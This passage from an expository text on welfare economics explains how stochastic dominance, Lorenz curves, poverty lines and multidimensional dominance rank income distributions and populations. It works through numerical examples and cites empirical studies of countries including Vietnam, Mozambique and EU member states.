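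The argument fails for people who know how the change will affect their rank. The third person in the table is certain to move from the third rank to the second, so this person's probabilities of holding each rank differ between A and B, and this person prefers A. If a reform takes effect in fifty years, people may be uncertain enough for Saposnik's argument to apply directly. If the losers already know who they are, they must set that knowledge aside to reason from behind the veil of ignorance. They would need a reason to do so, and the obvious one is that it shouldn't matter who holds which position, but they dispute that principle.

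### Comparing populations of different sizes

A permutation can't match the members of a four-person society with those of a five-person society. First-order dominance avoids this problem by ignoring population size, which gives the same result as copying both societies until they are equally large. Five copies of the first and four copies of the second each contain 20 people, so we can compare them rank by rank. The economist Hugh Dalton proposed the underlying principle in 1920, that replicating a population exactly leaves its inequality unchanged. Le Breton shows that if welfare comparisons obey the same principle as well as anonymity, they depend only on the proportion of people at each income.

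Trannoy and Weymark (2007), in *Dominance Criteria for Critical-Level Generalized Utilitarianism*, point out that this amounts to measuring welfare per person. Cockburn, Duclos and Zabsonré (2012), in *Is the value of humanity increasing?*, give the disturbing example of a study which estimated that after 15 years AIDS would reduce total household income in Côte d'Ivoire by about 6%, but leave average income, inequality and poverty almost unchanged. Measured per person, the epidemic would have done almost no harm. Hassoun (2014), in *Variable Population Poverty Comparisons*, argues that the copying principle looks innocuous but conflicts with other plausible principles, and that this reopens the question of whether to measure poverty by the share of people who are poor or by their number.

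The main alternative comes from Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson, who in 1984 proposed choosing a critical level, c, at which adding a person makes society neither better nor worse. Social welfare is then

W = Σ [g(xᵢ) − g(c)],

where g is an increasing function and the sum runs over everyone who exists. To compare two societies, we add people with exactly c to the smaller one until the sizes match, and then compare the two rank by rank.

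Suppose that one person joins the society with incomes C = (20, 25, 25, 30), and nobody else's income changes. Whether the larger society is better depends on the method:

| Newcomer's income | Copying | Critical level 15 | Critical level 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Worse | Worse | Better |
| 20 | Worse | Better | Better |
| 25 | Unranked | Better | Better |
| 30 | Better | Better | Better |

Under copying, adding a newcomer with 20 counts as a loss because it lowers the average, even though the other four are no worse off. With a critical level of zero, adding any newcomer in the table counts as an improvement. If income stands for well-being and g(x) = x, this is total utilitarianism, which leads to what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion: for any population with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. A positive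 critical level avoids this conclusion, but a level of 15 counts the existence of someone with 12 as a loss, even though that person may be glad to be alive.

*Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) uses stochastic dominance to argue for the total view. Its main new axiom applies dominance only to people who are certain to exist, so it does not require comparing existing with never existing.

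People who can't settle on one critical level can use a range and accept a ranking only if it holds throughout. Trannoy and Weymark prove that only the two ends need checking. Raising the critical level always favours the smaller society, so the larger one ranks higher throughout the range if it does so at the top, and the smaller one if it does so at the bottom. With a range from 0 to 15, the newcomer with 12 leaves the two societies unranked.

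For a given critical level c, the larger society dominates if it has no more people at or below any income under c, and no fewer people above any income from c upwards. The test compares numbers of people, not shares. Cockburn and colleagues applied this kind of test to 173 countries and concluded that the world of 2005 was better than the less populous world of 1990 for any critical level up to $1,288 of consumption per person a year. In sub-Saharan Africa, the limit was only $230.

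Trannoy and Weymark expect a sensible critical income to be below an absolute poverty line. The World Bank's line at the time, $1.25 a day, comes to about $456 a year, so the result for the world holds for any critical income Trannoy and Weymark would consider likely. The result for sub-Saharan Africa does not, because a critical income between $230 and $456 would leave the two years unranked or rank 1990 higher.

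## How do Lorenz curves and poverty lines rank incomes when first-order dominance fails?

First-order dominance cannot rank C and A, because C has higher incomes at the two lowest ranks and lower incomes at the two highest. Both societies have a total income of 100, but many people would call C better because it divides that total more equally. The theory of risk has a precise version of this judgement.

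Le Breton thinks the French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm was the first to see this, in work from 1967 and 1969. Atkinson made the connection independently in *On the measurement of inequality* (1970). Aaberge and sixteen co-authors (2017) recall that Atkinson learned of Kolm's 1969 paper only after a journal had accepted his own article.

### Lorenz curves and transfers

A Lorenz curve shows what share of total income goes to the poorest fraction p of the population. The poorest quarter, half and three quarters receive 20%, 45% and 70% of all income in C, but only 10%, 30% and 60% in A. One distribution Lorenz dominates another if its curve is never below the other's, so C Lorenz dominates A.

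Economists had mostly used the Lorenz curve to describe inequality, but Atkinson's theorem gave it an ethical meaning. For two distributions with the same mean, x Lorenz dominates y if and only if the average of u(income) is at least as high in x as in y for every concave function u. A planner with a concave u is averse to inequality, just as a gambler with a concave u is averse to risk. All such planners rank C at least as high as A.

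The theorem can also be stated in terms of transfers. A progressive (Pigou–Dalton) transfer takes income from a richer person and gives it to a poorer one, without leaving the recipient richer than the donor was. It is the reverse of a mean-preserving spread. With equal means, x Lorenz dominates y exactly when progressive transfers can turn y into x.

To find the transfers, write both distributions in ascending order. Take the lowest rank at which y has more than x, and the nearest rank below it at which y has less. Move income down from one to the other until either of them matches x, then repeat. The order never changes, x still dominates, and every step brings at least one more rank into line, so n people need at most n − 1 transfers. For A and C, the third person gives 5 to the second and then the fourth gives 10 to the first:

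(10, 20, 30, 40) → (10, 25, 25, 40) → (20, 25, 25, 30).

Atkinson assumed that a planner averages a function of each person's income. Partha Dasgupta, Amartya Sen and David Starrett showed in 1973 that this assumption isn't necessary. If two distributions have the same mean and one Lorenz dominates the other, the dominant one has at least as much welfare under every S-concave social welfare function. An S-concave function doesn't depend on who holds which income and never falls after a progressive transfer. Le Breton points out that their result on transfers was already in Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya's 1934 book.

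The Gini coefficient gives an S-concave measure of welfare that isn't an average of u(income), because each person's weight depends on their rank. If two people are drawn at random, and the same person can come up twice, the Gini coefficient is the average gap between their incomes divided by twice the mean income. The welfare measure is the mean income multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient. It equals the average of the lower of the two incomes, which is 18.75 in A and 23.125 in C. The weights from poorest to richest are 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16, the same as those of the earlier pessimist with π(p) = p².

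### When total incomes differ

C also Lorenz dominates B, where the poorest quarter, half and three quarters receive about 14%, 33% and 62% of income. But B's total income is 105, which is 5 more than C's, and a planner might accept some inequality in return for the extra income.

Lorenz curves are a poor guide to welfare when total incomes differ. Bellù and Liberati (2005), in *Social Welfare Analysis of Income Distributions*, give two examples that start from incomes of (3, 6, 9, 12, 15). If the richest person loses 2, the new distribution Lorenz dominates the old one, although nobody has gained. If the middle person gains 2 instead, nobody has lost, but the curves cross because the two poorest people's share of income falls from 20% to 19.1%.

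Anthony Shorrocks dealt with this in 1983 by using amounts of income in place of shares. The generalized Lorenz curve plots the total income of the poorest share p of the population, divided by population size. For four people, its heights are a quarter of these cumulative totals:

| Poorest | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 30 | 60 | 100 |
| B | 15 | 35 | 65 | 105 |
| C | 20 | 45 | 70 | 100 |

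Shorrocks's theorem is that income distribution x has a generalized Lorenz curve at least as high as distribution y's everywhere if and only if the average of u(income) is at least as high in x as in y for every *increasing* concave u. Generalized Lorenz dominance is therefore equivalent to second-order dominance. Mathematicians already knew this result.

A short argument connects the two. Let Tₖ be the total income of the k poorest people, and S(z) the total amount by which incomes fall short of z. Then

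S(z) = the largest value of kz − Tₖ over all k from 0 to n,

because including the kth person adds z − xₖ, which is positive only for people below z. Raising every Tₖ therefore cannot increase any shortfall. In the other direction,

Tₖ = the largest value of kz − S(z) over all z,

which occurs at z = xₖ, so reducing every shortfall cannot lower any Tₖ.

The totals therefore give the same rankings as the shortfalls did for gambles. B and C both dominate A, but the curves for B and C cross, because C has the higher total for the poorest one, two and three people and B has the higher total for all four.

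Ranking B and C requires deciding how much equality is worth. Atkinson proposed doing this with the "equally distributed equivalent" income, the amount that would produce the same welfare as the actual distribution if everybody had it. *The econometrics of inequality and poverty* (Lubrano, 2017) sets out a version with the utility function u(x) = x^(1−ε)/(1−ε), or u(x) = log x when ε = 1, where a larger ε means more aversion to inequality.

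| ε | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 26.25 | 25 |
| 1/2 | 23.6 | 25.4 | 24.9 |
| 1 | 22.1 | 24.5 | 24.7 |
| 2 | 19.2 | 22.9 | 24.5 |

A planner with ε = 1/2 prefers B to C, while one with ε = 1 prefers C. Atkinson found that rankings of real countries were just as sensitive to the choice of ε.

Using a standard measure of inequality to rank distributions whose Lorenz curves cross still involves a choice about how to rank them, but hides it. Schwartz and Winship, in *The Welfare Approach to Measuring Inequality*, applied four common measures to data for twelve countries from around 1950, in which 50 of the 66 pairs of Lorenz curves crossed. Sweden ranked fourth and India eleventh by the Gini coefficient, but Sweden ranked eleventh and India third by the standard deviation of log income.

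### Poverty lines

People also disagree about where to draw a poverty line. Atkinson (1987), in *On the Measurement of Poverty*, describes a 1920 inquiry into dockers' pay, where the statistician Arthur Bowley's evidence for the employers included a minimum basket of goods. The union leader Ernest Bevin bought the recommended diet, brought in a few scraps of bacon, fish and bread on a plate, and asked whether this was enough breakfast for a man who carries heavy bags of grain all day.

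One response is to compare poverty at every line that anyone might defend, and accept only the rankings that hold at all of them. The result depends on what one measures. The headcount is the share of people below the line. The poverty gap is the average amount by which people fall short of it, counting zero for anyone above. For A and C, the figures at two lines are:

| Line | People below in A | People below in C | Total gap in A | Total gap in C |
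|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 2 | 1 | 14 | 2 |
| 27 | 2 | 3 | 24 | 11 |

The headcount is lower in C at a poverty line of 22 but lower in A at a line of 27. The poverty gap is lower in C than in A at both lines, and no higher at any other line.

James Foster and Anthony Shorrocks gave the general result connecting poverty comparisons to stochastic dominance in *Poverty orderings and welfare dominance* (1988). The headcount at line z is essentially F(z), so x first-order dominates y exactly when x's headcount is no higher than y's at every line. The poverty gap at z is the expected shortfall below z, which is also used in the theory of risk, so x second-order dominates y exactly when x's poverty gap is no higher than y's at every line. If the line has no upper limit, comparing poverty gaps is therefore the same as comparing generalized Lorenz curves.

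Setting an upper limit on the poverty line makes more rankings possible. The poverty gap is lower in C than in B at every line from 15 up to 35, and lower in B at every line above 35. B and C therefore have no second-order ranking, but anyone sure that the line should be below 35 can say that B has more poverty.

Atkinson applied this approach to the United States, using poverty lines from half to one and a half times the official line. The headcount was higher in 1982 than in 1979 at every line in this range, so poverty had risen whichever line was used. The curves for 1974 and 1979 crossed at the official line, where the headcounts were equal. But fewer people had very low incomes in 1974, so the poverty gap was smaller that year at the official line and for some distance on either side.

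Setting a lower limit on the poverty line can be misleading. At every line between 25 and 30, A has a lower headcount than C but a larger poverty gap, because the gap also depends on how far the poorest people's incomes fall below 25.

People who agree on the line may still disagree about how to measure poverty. Suppose a measure gives each person a score that is zero at or above the line and never rises with income, then averages the scores. Atkinson proved that all such measures with continuous scores agree only if first-order dominance holds at every income up to the highest admissible line. For instance, fixing the line at 27 is not enough to rank A and C. A score of 1 up to an income of 25, falling steadily to 0 at 27, gives totals of 2 in A and 3 in C.

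If each further unit of lost income must also raise the score by at least as much as the one before, all measures that meet this condition rank two distributions the same way when one has smaller poverty gaps at every line up to the limit. They all show at least as much poverty in A as in C. In 1984, Foster, Joel Greer and Erik Thorbecke proposed a widely used family of measures that average (1 − x/z)^α over the population, counting zero for people above the line. The measure is the headcount when α = 0 and the poverty gap as a fraction of the line when α = 1. All measures in the family with α ≥ 1 meet the condition.

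The headcount violates the principle of transfers because it can fall when income moves from the very poor to the less poor. With a line of 27, moving 3 from the person in C with 20 to one of those with 25 reduces the number of poor people from three to two. Atkinson nevertheless thought the headcount defensible for people who regard a minimum income as a basic right and want to know how many are denied it. They have no reason to accept the principle of transfers in this context, and without it they cannot use second-order dominance to rank A and C.

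### Transfers that matter more lower down

Another way to rank more pairs is to assume more about transfers. *More on the measurement of inequality* (Atkinson 2008), written in 1973 but published much later, uses third-order dominance to compare distributions whose Lorenz curves cross. F third-order dominates G when the average *squared* shortfall below x is no larger under F than under G at any x. In terms of poverty, this means that the average squared poverty gap is no larger under F at any poverty line. Squaring gives one person's gap of 10 the same weight as four people's gaps of 5.

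Third-order dominance adds a condition on u. As income rises, each extra unit must still add less than the one before, but the additions must now shrink more and more slowly. A transfer between two people a given distance apart then does more good if both are poorer. Shorrocks and Foster (1987), in *Transfer Sensitive Inequality Measures*, express this idea with a "favourable composite transfer", which combines a progressive transfer with a regressive one higher up. For example:

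(10, 20, 30, 30) → (15, 15, 25, 35).

Suppose four people have incomes of 10, 20, 30 and 30. The second person gives 5 to the first, and the third gives 5 to the fourth. The mean and variance don't change. The cumulative totals go from 10, 30, 60 and 90 to 15, 30, 55 and 90, so the Lorenz curves cross. But the average squared shortfall is no larger after the change at any poverty line, so the new distribution dominates in the third order. Davies and Hoy (1994), in *The Normative Significance of Using 3rd-Degree Stochastic-Dominance in Comparing Income Distributions*, call such a combination a "Rawlsian composite transfer", after Rawls's concern for the worst off.

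Someone can be averse to inequality and still reject this. A person who values income equally up to 30 and not at all beyond it sees no benefit in the transfer at the bottom and a loss of 5 at the top. The Gini coefficient is the same before and after, because its weights depend on people's ranks and not on their income levels.

Third-order rankings are also less robust than Lorenz rankings. Le Breton and Peluso (2006), in *Third-Degree Stochastic Dominance and the von-Neumann-Morgenstern Independence Property*, observe that third-order rankings violate an independence condition. If the richest person gets another 20 in both distributions above, they become (10, 20, 30, 50) and (15, 15, 25, 55). The second now has a higher variance with the same mean, so it no longer dominates. This change would not alter a generalized Lorenz ranking, because it adds the same 20 to both totals.

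Distributions can also be compared at higher orders. In Lubrano's notes, the comparison at order s uses the average of each shortfall raised to the power s − 1, divided by a constant. Dominance at any order implies dominance at every higher order, so moving to a higher order can only add rankings, though no order ranks B and C.

B cannot dominate, because at any x between 15 and 20 it has a shortfall and C has none. C cannot dominate either. Once x exceeds every income, the average of (x − income)^(s−1) is

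x^(s−1) − (s−1)x^(s−2) × mean + terms in lower powers of x.

B has the higher mean, so it has the smaller average shortfall when x is large enough. Going to a higher order only moves the crossing to a larger x, from 35 in the second order to 57.5 in the third and about 87.5 in the fourth. No order can rank B and C, because the square root and the logarithm satisfy the conditions on u for every order but rank the two distributions differently.

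A different kind of assumption, a minimum level of aversion to inequality, does rank B and C. The Watts index of poverty averages the logarithm of z/x over the population, again counting zero for people above the line. According to *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, one distribution has no more poverty than another on this index at every line exactly when the logarithms of its incomes show generalized Lorenz dominance over the other's. C passes this test against B, so every planner at least as averse to inequality as logarithmic utility implies ranks C at least as high.

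In *A Theory for Ranking Distribution Functions*, Aaberge, Havnes and Mogstad (2014) propose a framework that completely ranks any set of distributions and expresses welfare differences in money.

### Comparing changes in inequality

Lorenz dominance can show that a reform reduced inequality, but not that it did so more than another reform elsewhere. *Dynamic Lorenz Dominance* (Carbonell-Nicolau, 2026) extends it to such comparisons. With population and total income fixed, one change reduces inequality at least as much as another if, for every k, it raises the sum of the k lowest incomes by at least as much.

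Suppose the richest person gives 1.5 to the poorest in each of two societies, one with incomes of (1, 4, 10) and the other with (4, 5, 6). Incomes become (2.5, 4, 8.5) in the first and, once sorted, (4.5, 5, 5.5) in the second. The cumulative totals rise by 1.5, 1.5 and 0 in the first society, but only by 0.5, 0.5 and 0 in the second, where the donor and recipient change places. Inequality therefore falls more in the first society, even though the second is more equal before and after the transfer.

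Carbonell-Nicolau derives this criterion from two principles. First, the comparison must ignore who holds which income in each period. Second, among progressive transfers that leave everyone's rank unchanged, one reduces inequality more than another if it moves more income, or if its donor ranks higher and its recipient ranks lower. A ranking of changes satisfies both principles if and only if it is consistent with the criterion.

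The criterion does not depend on how poor the recipients are. It treats the change from (10, 30) to (20, 20) as equal to the change from (0, 40) to (10, 30), since the poorer person gains 10 each time. The variance, however, falls by 100 in the first case and 300 in the second. People who think transfers matter more at lower incomes would also object, because only the second change helps somebody who has nothing. Carbonell-Nicolau suggests adding that view as a further axiom, which would make the ranking more complete.

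### Can redistribution hurt the poor through prices?

All these results assume that a person with more income is better off. That assumption is safe when prices stay the same, but redistribution can change prices. Foster, Majumdar and Mitra (1990), in *Inequality and Welfare in Market Economies*, construct an economy in which greater equality of income lowers welfare.

Three people with identical tastes trade two goods. Two of them start with 8 units of the first good and 4 of the second, while the third starts with 80 and 40. At the market price, the two poor people spend everything on the first good. The third person then gives a tenth of this endowment away, almost all of it to the second person:

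| | Income share before | Income share after | Utility before | Utility after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 8.3% | 8.4% | 600 | 594 |
| Second person | 8.3% | 16.6% | 600 | 601 |
| Third person | 83.3% | 75.0% | 610 | 609 |

The second person spends most of the gift on the first good, while the third person would have spent only half of it that way. Demand for the first good rises, and its price relative to the second goes from 1 to about 1.14. The first person, who buys nothing else, received too little to make up for this. (The article puts the new price at 7/6 and the utilities at 593, 601 and 608, but at that price the second person would also want some of the second good. Allowing for this gives the figures in the table and the same conclusion.)

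The new income distribution Lorenz dominates the old one, yet the old distribution of utility is better under every increasing S-concave welfare function. The example shows only that this can happen, because it relies on a utility function that is very steep below 600 and almost flat above it. Foster and colleagues also prove that the problem cannot arise with only two people if each starting allocation leads to a single equilibrium price. Nor can it arise when everybody, rich or poor, would divide an extra dollar between the goods in the same way, because redistribution then leaves prices unchanged.

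Their remedy is to value everyone's bundle in both allocations at the prices people faced when they chose their bundles in the first. If the first allocation's distribution of spending then generalized Lorenz dominates the second's, the first allocation has higher welfare, because people could have afforded suitable averages of the second allocation's bundles but chose something else. In the three-person example, this test ranks neither allocation above the other at either set of prices, so it does not lead to the mistaken conclusion that redistribution helped.

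The remedy still assumes that everyone has the same utility function, an assumption Foster and colleagues defend only as a way to keep the analysis manageable. It also requires market prices, so it cannot be used for things people do not buy, such as health.

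## How are populations compared when welfare has several dimensions?

Household surveys often record whether a child goes to school, whether the home has a toilet, and whether a person's health is good, fair or bad. Each indicator has an obvious order from worse to better, but there are no prices for weighing a toilet against a year of school.

Many indices combine the dimensions by choosing weights. The United Nations' Human Development Index gives equal weight to health, education and living standards, and people who prefer other weights may rank countries differently. Dominance can sometimes rank populations without weights.

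### What separate comparisons miss

The simplest method without weights is to compare one indicator at a time, but this ignores whether the same people lack several things. In the earlier example with two goods, P gives half of the population both goods and the other half neither, while Q gives everybody exactly one. Half of the people have each good under both P and Q, so comparing the goods separately shows no difference.

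Arndt, Siersbæk and Østerdal (2015), in *Multidimensional first-order dominance comparisons of population wellbeing*, give an example in which income and health are each either adequate or not. Call the three populations L, M and N:

| Adequate | L | M | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Income only | 25% | 25% | 10% |
| Health only | 25% | 25% | 10% |
| Both | 40% | 25% | 50% |

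In population L, 65% of people have an adequate income and 65% have adequate health, compared with 60% for each in population N. L therefore has the higher weighted average of the two rates, whatever the weights. But more people in N have both, so someone who thinks a good life requires both could reasonably prefer N.

Hussain, Siersbæk and Østerdal (2017) compared 24 countries by income, self-reported health and education in *Multidimensional Welfare Comparisons of EU Member States*. In 2005, Sweden dominated Spain on each dimension separately but not on all three jointly.

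### Moving people from better to worse outcomes

The definition of dominance for partly ranked outcomes applies here unchanged: the dominant population has at least as large a share of its people in every upper set. Tarp and Østerdal (2007), in *Multivariate Discrete First Order Stochastic Dominance*, also express this in terms of poverty. One population dominates another if its poverty rate is no higher wherever the line between poor and non-poor falls, as long as anyone worse off than a poor person also counts as poor. With two yes-or-no indicators, there are four ways to draw the line:

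| Who counts as poor | L | M | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who lack both | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| People who lack income | 35% | 50% | 40% |
| People who lack health | 35% | 50% | 40% |
| People who lack either or both | 60% | 75% | 50% |

Population L has less poverty than population M by all four definitions, so L dominates M. L has less poverty than population N by the first three definitions but more by the fourth, so dominance does not rank L and N.

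The mass-transfer theorem describes the same order without mentioning upper sets. For finitely many outcomes:

f dominates g if and only if a finite number of moves, each shifting some probability from one outcome to a worse one, turns f into g.

One outcome is worse than another if it is no better on any indicator and worse on at least one. Moving 15% of L's population from "both" to "neither" gives M. No series of moves to worse outcomes turns L into N, because N has more people with both than L does, and such moves can't add anyone to the best outcome.

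One direction of the theorem is easy, since a downward move can take people out of an upper set but never into one. The other follows from Strassen's theorem, which gives a monotone coupling, and this is a transport plan that moves probability only downwards. Tarp and Østerdal instead start with any moves that turn f into g, and redirect those that do not go downwards until all of them do. They thought that the equivalence was new. Range and Østerdal (2019) acknowledge in *First-order Dominance* that it follows from Strassen's work, and credit a direct proof to a 2010 article by Østerdal.

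### Checking dominance with a linear programme

Testing every upper set quickly becomes impractical as indicators or levels are added. Excluding the empty set and the set of all outcomes, two yes-or-no indicators have 4 upper sets, three have 18 and five have 7,579. Three indicators with four levels each have more than 232,000.

The mass-transfer theorem provides a faster method, which Mosler and Scarsini described in 1991. Let t(x, y) be the amount of probability to move from x to a worse outcome y. Then f dominates g exactly when there are non-negative amounts that satisfy, at every outcome x,

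f(x) + Σ t(w, x) − Σ t(x, y) = g(x),

where w runs over the outcomes better than x, and y over the outcomes worse than x. The first sum is everything that arrives at x, and the second is everything that leaves. This is a linear programme with nothing to maximise, because all that matters is whether a solution exists. For five yes-or-no indicators, it has 32 equations and 211 unknown amounts.

Range and Østerdal simplify the problem further. If an outcome receives probability and passes it on, that probability can instead move straight to its final destination. So probability only needs to move from outcomes that have too much under f to outcomes that have too little, as a firm might ship goods from warehouses to shops. With n outcomes, n − 1 moves are always enough. For two indicators, Range and Østerdal found a method whose running time grows in proportion to the number of outcomes.

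Hussain and colleagues checked all 116,424 inequalities for their sixty possible outcomes. They point out that rounding errors in a linear programme can make one distribution appear to dominate another when it narrowly fails to.

### Do the dimensions substitute for each other?

For any utility function u, the average under P minus the average under Q is

½[u(1,1) + u(0,0) − u(1,0) − u(0,1)].

This is positive for complements, such as the two gloves, where each good adds more for people who already have the other, and negative for substitutes, such as the two keys, where each adds less. Dominance allows for both cases, so it ranks neither P nor Q above the other.

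Anthony Atkinson and François Bourguignon showed in 1982 how to rank more pairs of populations by assuming one case or the other. The **lower-orthant order** ranks one population above another if, for every possible outcome, its share of people at or below that outcome on every indicator is no larger than the other's. The **upper-orthant order** ranks it higher if, for every possible outcome, its share of people at or above that outcome on every indicator is no smaller. This is the "at least as good as a" test from the discussion of couplings.

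| Share of people | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| At or below (0,0) | 1/2 | 0 |
| At or below (1,0) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| At or below (0,1) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| At or above (1,0) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| At or above (0,1) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| At or above (1,1) | 1/2 | 0 |

The lower-orthant order ranks Q above P because nobody in Q lacks both goods, while the upper-orthant order ranks P above Q because nobody in Q has both. With two dimensions, the lower-orthant order ranks one population above another exactly when its average utility is at least as high under every increasing utility function that treats the dimensions as substitutes. The upper-orthant order applies the same test with increasing utility functions that treat them as complements.

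A lower-orthant ranking also has a description in terms of moves. Marling, Range and colleagues (2018), in *Decomposing Bivariate Dominance for Social Welfare Comparisons*, show how to turn the higher-ranked distribution into the lower one using downward moves and "correlation-increasing switches". In the simplest case, a switch takes equal amounts from (1,0) and (0,1) and moves them to (0,0) and (1,1). This leaves each separate indicator unchanged. Marling and colleagues first move people downwards until the separate indicators match, and then make the switches. For L and N, with the shares listed in the order "neither, income only, health only, both", the steps are:

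(10, 25, 25, 40) → (15, 25, 25, 35) → (30, 10, 10, 50).

The first step moves 5% from "both" to "neither", and the second takes 15% from each middle group, so the lower-orthant order ranks L above N.

Several economists regard a correlation-increasing switch as an increase in inequality, since it concentrates disadvantages on the same people. Whether it makes a society worse depends on whether the dimensions are substitutes or complements. If income and health are substitutes, extra money does more good for the sick than for the healthy, and if they are complements, the reverse is true. Argyris, Østerdal and Hussain (2023), in *Value-driven Multidimensional Welfare Analysis*, find the assumption that they are complements troubling, because it supports redistributing income from less healthy people to healthier ones. They also doubt that it would hold at every level of health.

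The two orders described here use only the ranking of the levels. They therefore don't need cardinal indicators, in which the distances between levels are meaningful, although Hussain and colleagues say that Atkinson and Bourguignon's methods require them. The two orders do add a judgement about how the dimensions interact. With more than two dimensions, this judgement becomes harder to interpret because it has to cover interactions among three or more dimensions at once.

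The term "first-order dominance" has two meanings in this literature. Atkinson and Bourguignon, and many welfare economists after them, used it for orthant orders, while Østerdal and his co-authors use it for the order based on all upper sets. One article could therefore report that Q first-order dominates P and another that neither dominates, and both could be right. An assumption about the cross-derivative of utility, or about substitutes and complements, is a sign that an article uses an orthant order.

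### Households with different needs

A family of four needs more income than a person living alone. Economists usually adjust for this with an equivalence scale. The OECD-modified scale, which Hussain and colleagues use, counts the first adult as 1, each further person aged 14 or over as 0.5 and each younger child as 0.3. By this scale, a couple with two children under 14 needs 2.1 times as much income as a single adult. It is much easier to agree that the family needs more than to agree on exactly how much more.

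In 1987, Atkinson and Bourguignon proposed a criterion that requires only a ranking of needs. Muller and Trannoy (2012), in *Multidimensional inequality comparisons*, call it the sequential generalized Lorenz criterion. One society ranks above another if its generalized Lorenz curve is at least as high everywhere for the neediest households, and remains so as each next neediest group is added, until every household is included.

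Suppose that two of the four incomes in A and C belong to households with greater needs. C second-order dominates A when all four are included, so the result depends on the first stage:

| Needier households | Their incomes in A | Their incomes in C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 10, 20 | 20, 25 | C ranks higher |
| First and fourth | 10, 40 | 20, 30 | C ranks higher |
| Third and fourth | 30, 40 | 25, 30 | Unranked |

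In the last row, incomes are more equal in C, but the needier households are poorer.

To see why the criterion works with two groups, let v(x) be the social value of income x in a less needy household, and v(x) + w(x) its value in a needier one. Total welfare is then the sum of v over all households plus the sum of w over the needier ones. If v and w are increasing and concave, dominance at both stages ensures that neither sum is lower in the dominant distribution. Both stages are necessary because either v or w could be zero.

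The conditions on w mean that extra income does more good in a needier household, and that this difference shrinks as income rises. Muller and Trannoy defend the second condition by arguing that rich people may deserve less compensation for illness than poor people.

The criterion assumes that both societies have the same proportion of households at each level of need. If the proportions differed, adding a constant to w could change the ranking, because the constant would count once for every needier household. Economists later extended the criterion to societies with different needs, but they had to make further assumptions about how welfare *levels* compare between the groups.

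### Child poverty in Vietnam and Mozambique

Arndt, Distante and colleagues (2012), in *Ordinal Welfare Comparisons with Multiple Discrete Indicators*, believed that they were the first to apply multidimensional first-order dominance to actual populations. They used household surveys from Vietnam in 2000 and 2006 and from Mozambique in 2003 and 2008, and looked at children aged 7 to 17. A child counted as deprived in the following cases:

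- **Water:** the household drinks surface water, or its nearest source is more than 15 minutes away.
- **Sanitation:** there is no improved latrine or toilet.
- **Shelter:** there are more than five people per room, or the home has no flooring material.
- **Education:** the child has never been to school.
- **Information:** the household has neither a television nor a radio.

The percentages of children who were deprived were:

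| | Vietnam 2000 | Vietnam 2006 | Mozambique 2003 | Mozambique 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 24.3 | 12.2 | 62.4 | 66.7 |
| Sanitation | 62.9 | 29.1 | 47.3 | 40.0 |
| Shelter | 39.6 | 21.6 | 69.7 | 54.0 |
| Education | 4.0 | 1.8 | 24.0 | 11.6 |
| Information | 23.1 | 12.9 | 38.2 | 36.5 |

In Vietnam, the 2006 distribution dominates the 2000 distribution. The share of children with none of the five deprivations rose from 28% to 54%. But the later distribution dominates the earlier one in only two of the eight regions, the South East and the Mekong River Delta.

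In Mozambique, the 2008 distribution does not dominate the 2003 distribution. Arndt and colleagues conclude that the gains were not broad enough, but the water figures alone rule out dominance, since a dominant population can't do worse on any indicator. The share of children with all five deprivations still fell from 7% to 2%, a large improvement that the dominance comparison does not reflect. Niassa was the only province whose later distribution dominated its earlier one.

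The surveys cover only samples of households, so different samples might have given different results. Arndt and colleagues checked this with a bootstrap. They drew 1,000 new samples from each survey by picking clusters of households at random, with replacement, and repeated every comparison. Vietnam's national improvement appeared in at least 99.5% of the repetitions. The improvements in the South East and Niassa appeared in only 54% and 53%, so those two results are sensitive to which households were sampled.

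Arndt and colleagues also compared regions within each country, along with the national, rural and urban populations. Dominance ranked 30 of the 55 pairs in Vietnam in 2000 and 33 in 2006. In Mozambique it ranked 43 of 91 pairs in 2003 and 37 in 2008, and they interpret this drop as a sign that regional inequality fell. Lower inequality could explain the drop, but a pair also becomes unranked if the poorer region overtakes the richer one on a single indicator while falling further behind on all the others.

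### More dimensions, fewer rankings

If one population dominates another on six indicators, it also dominates on any five of them, so adding an indicator can remove rankings but cannot create new ones.

Permanyer and Hussain (2018), in *First Order Dominance Techniques and Multidimensional Poverty Indices*, used surveys from 48 countries to measure how adding indicators reduces the share of country pairs that dominance can rank. They used ten yes-or-no indicators, which they also combined into five or three broader ones. A household passed a broader indicator only if it passed every indicator within it. Dominance ranked 47% of the 1,128 country pairs when they used three indicators, 31% with five and 10% with ten.

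In simulations, the loss is smaller when the indicators are strongly correlated. If people who lack one thing usually lack the others too, most people fall close to a single scale from worst off to best off, which makes populations easier to rank.

Unranked pairs can still differ noticeably in poverty. With all ten indicators, they differed by an average of 0.16 on a poverty index that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.34 for ranked pairs.

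Combining dimensions also left far fewer pairs of countries ranked in Hussain and colleagues' study of Europe. Of the 276 pairs in 2005, dominance ranked 241 by income, 179 by health and 151 by education, but only 45 by all three together. Hussain and colleagues used four levels of income, five of health and three of education. Fewer levels would have allowed more rankings, but the results would have depended more on where the cut-offs were.

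To rank all the countries, Hussain and colleagues scored each one by the number of countries it dominates minus the number that dominate it. Germany and the United Kingdom tied for first in 2005. The scores depend on which countries are in the study, so adding another could reverse the order of two countries when neither dominates the other.

Argyris and colleagues take a different approach and add value judgements one at a time. They compared 31 European countries by income, health and education, mostly with data from 2019:

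| Assumptions, each added to those above | Pairs ranked, out of 465 |
|---|---|
| More is better | 45 |
| Utility is concave | 86 |
| Trade-offs between health and income | 132 |
| Trade-offs between health and education | 239 |
| Trade-offs between income and education | 410 |
| Better health matters more at low incomes | 426 |

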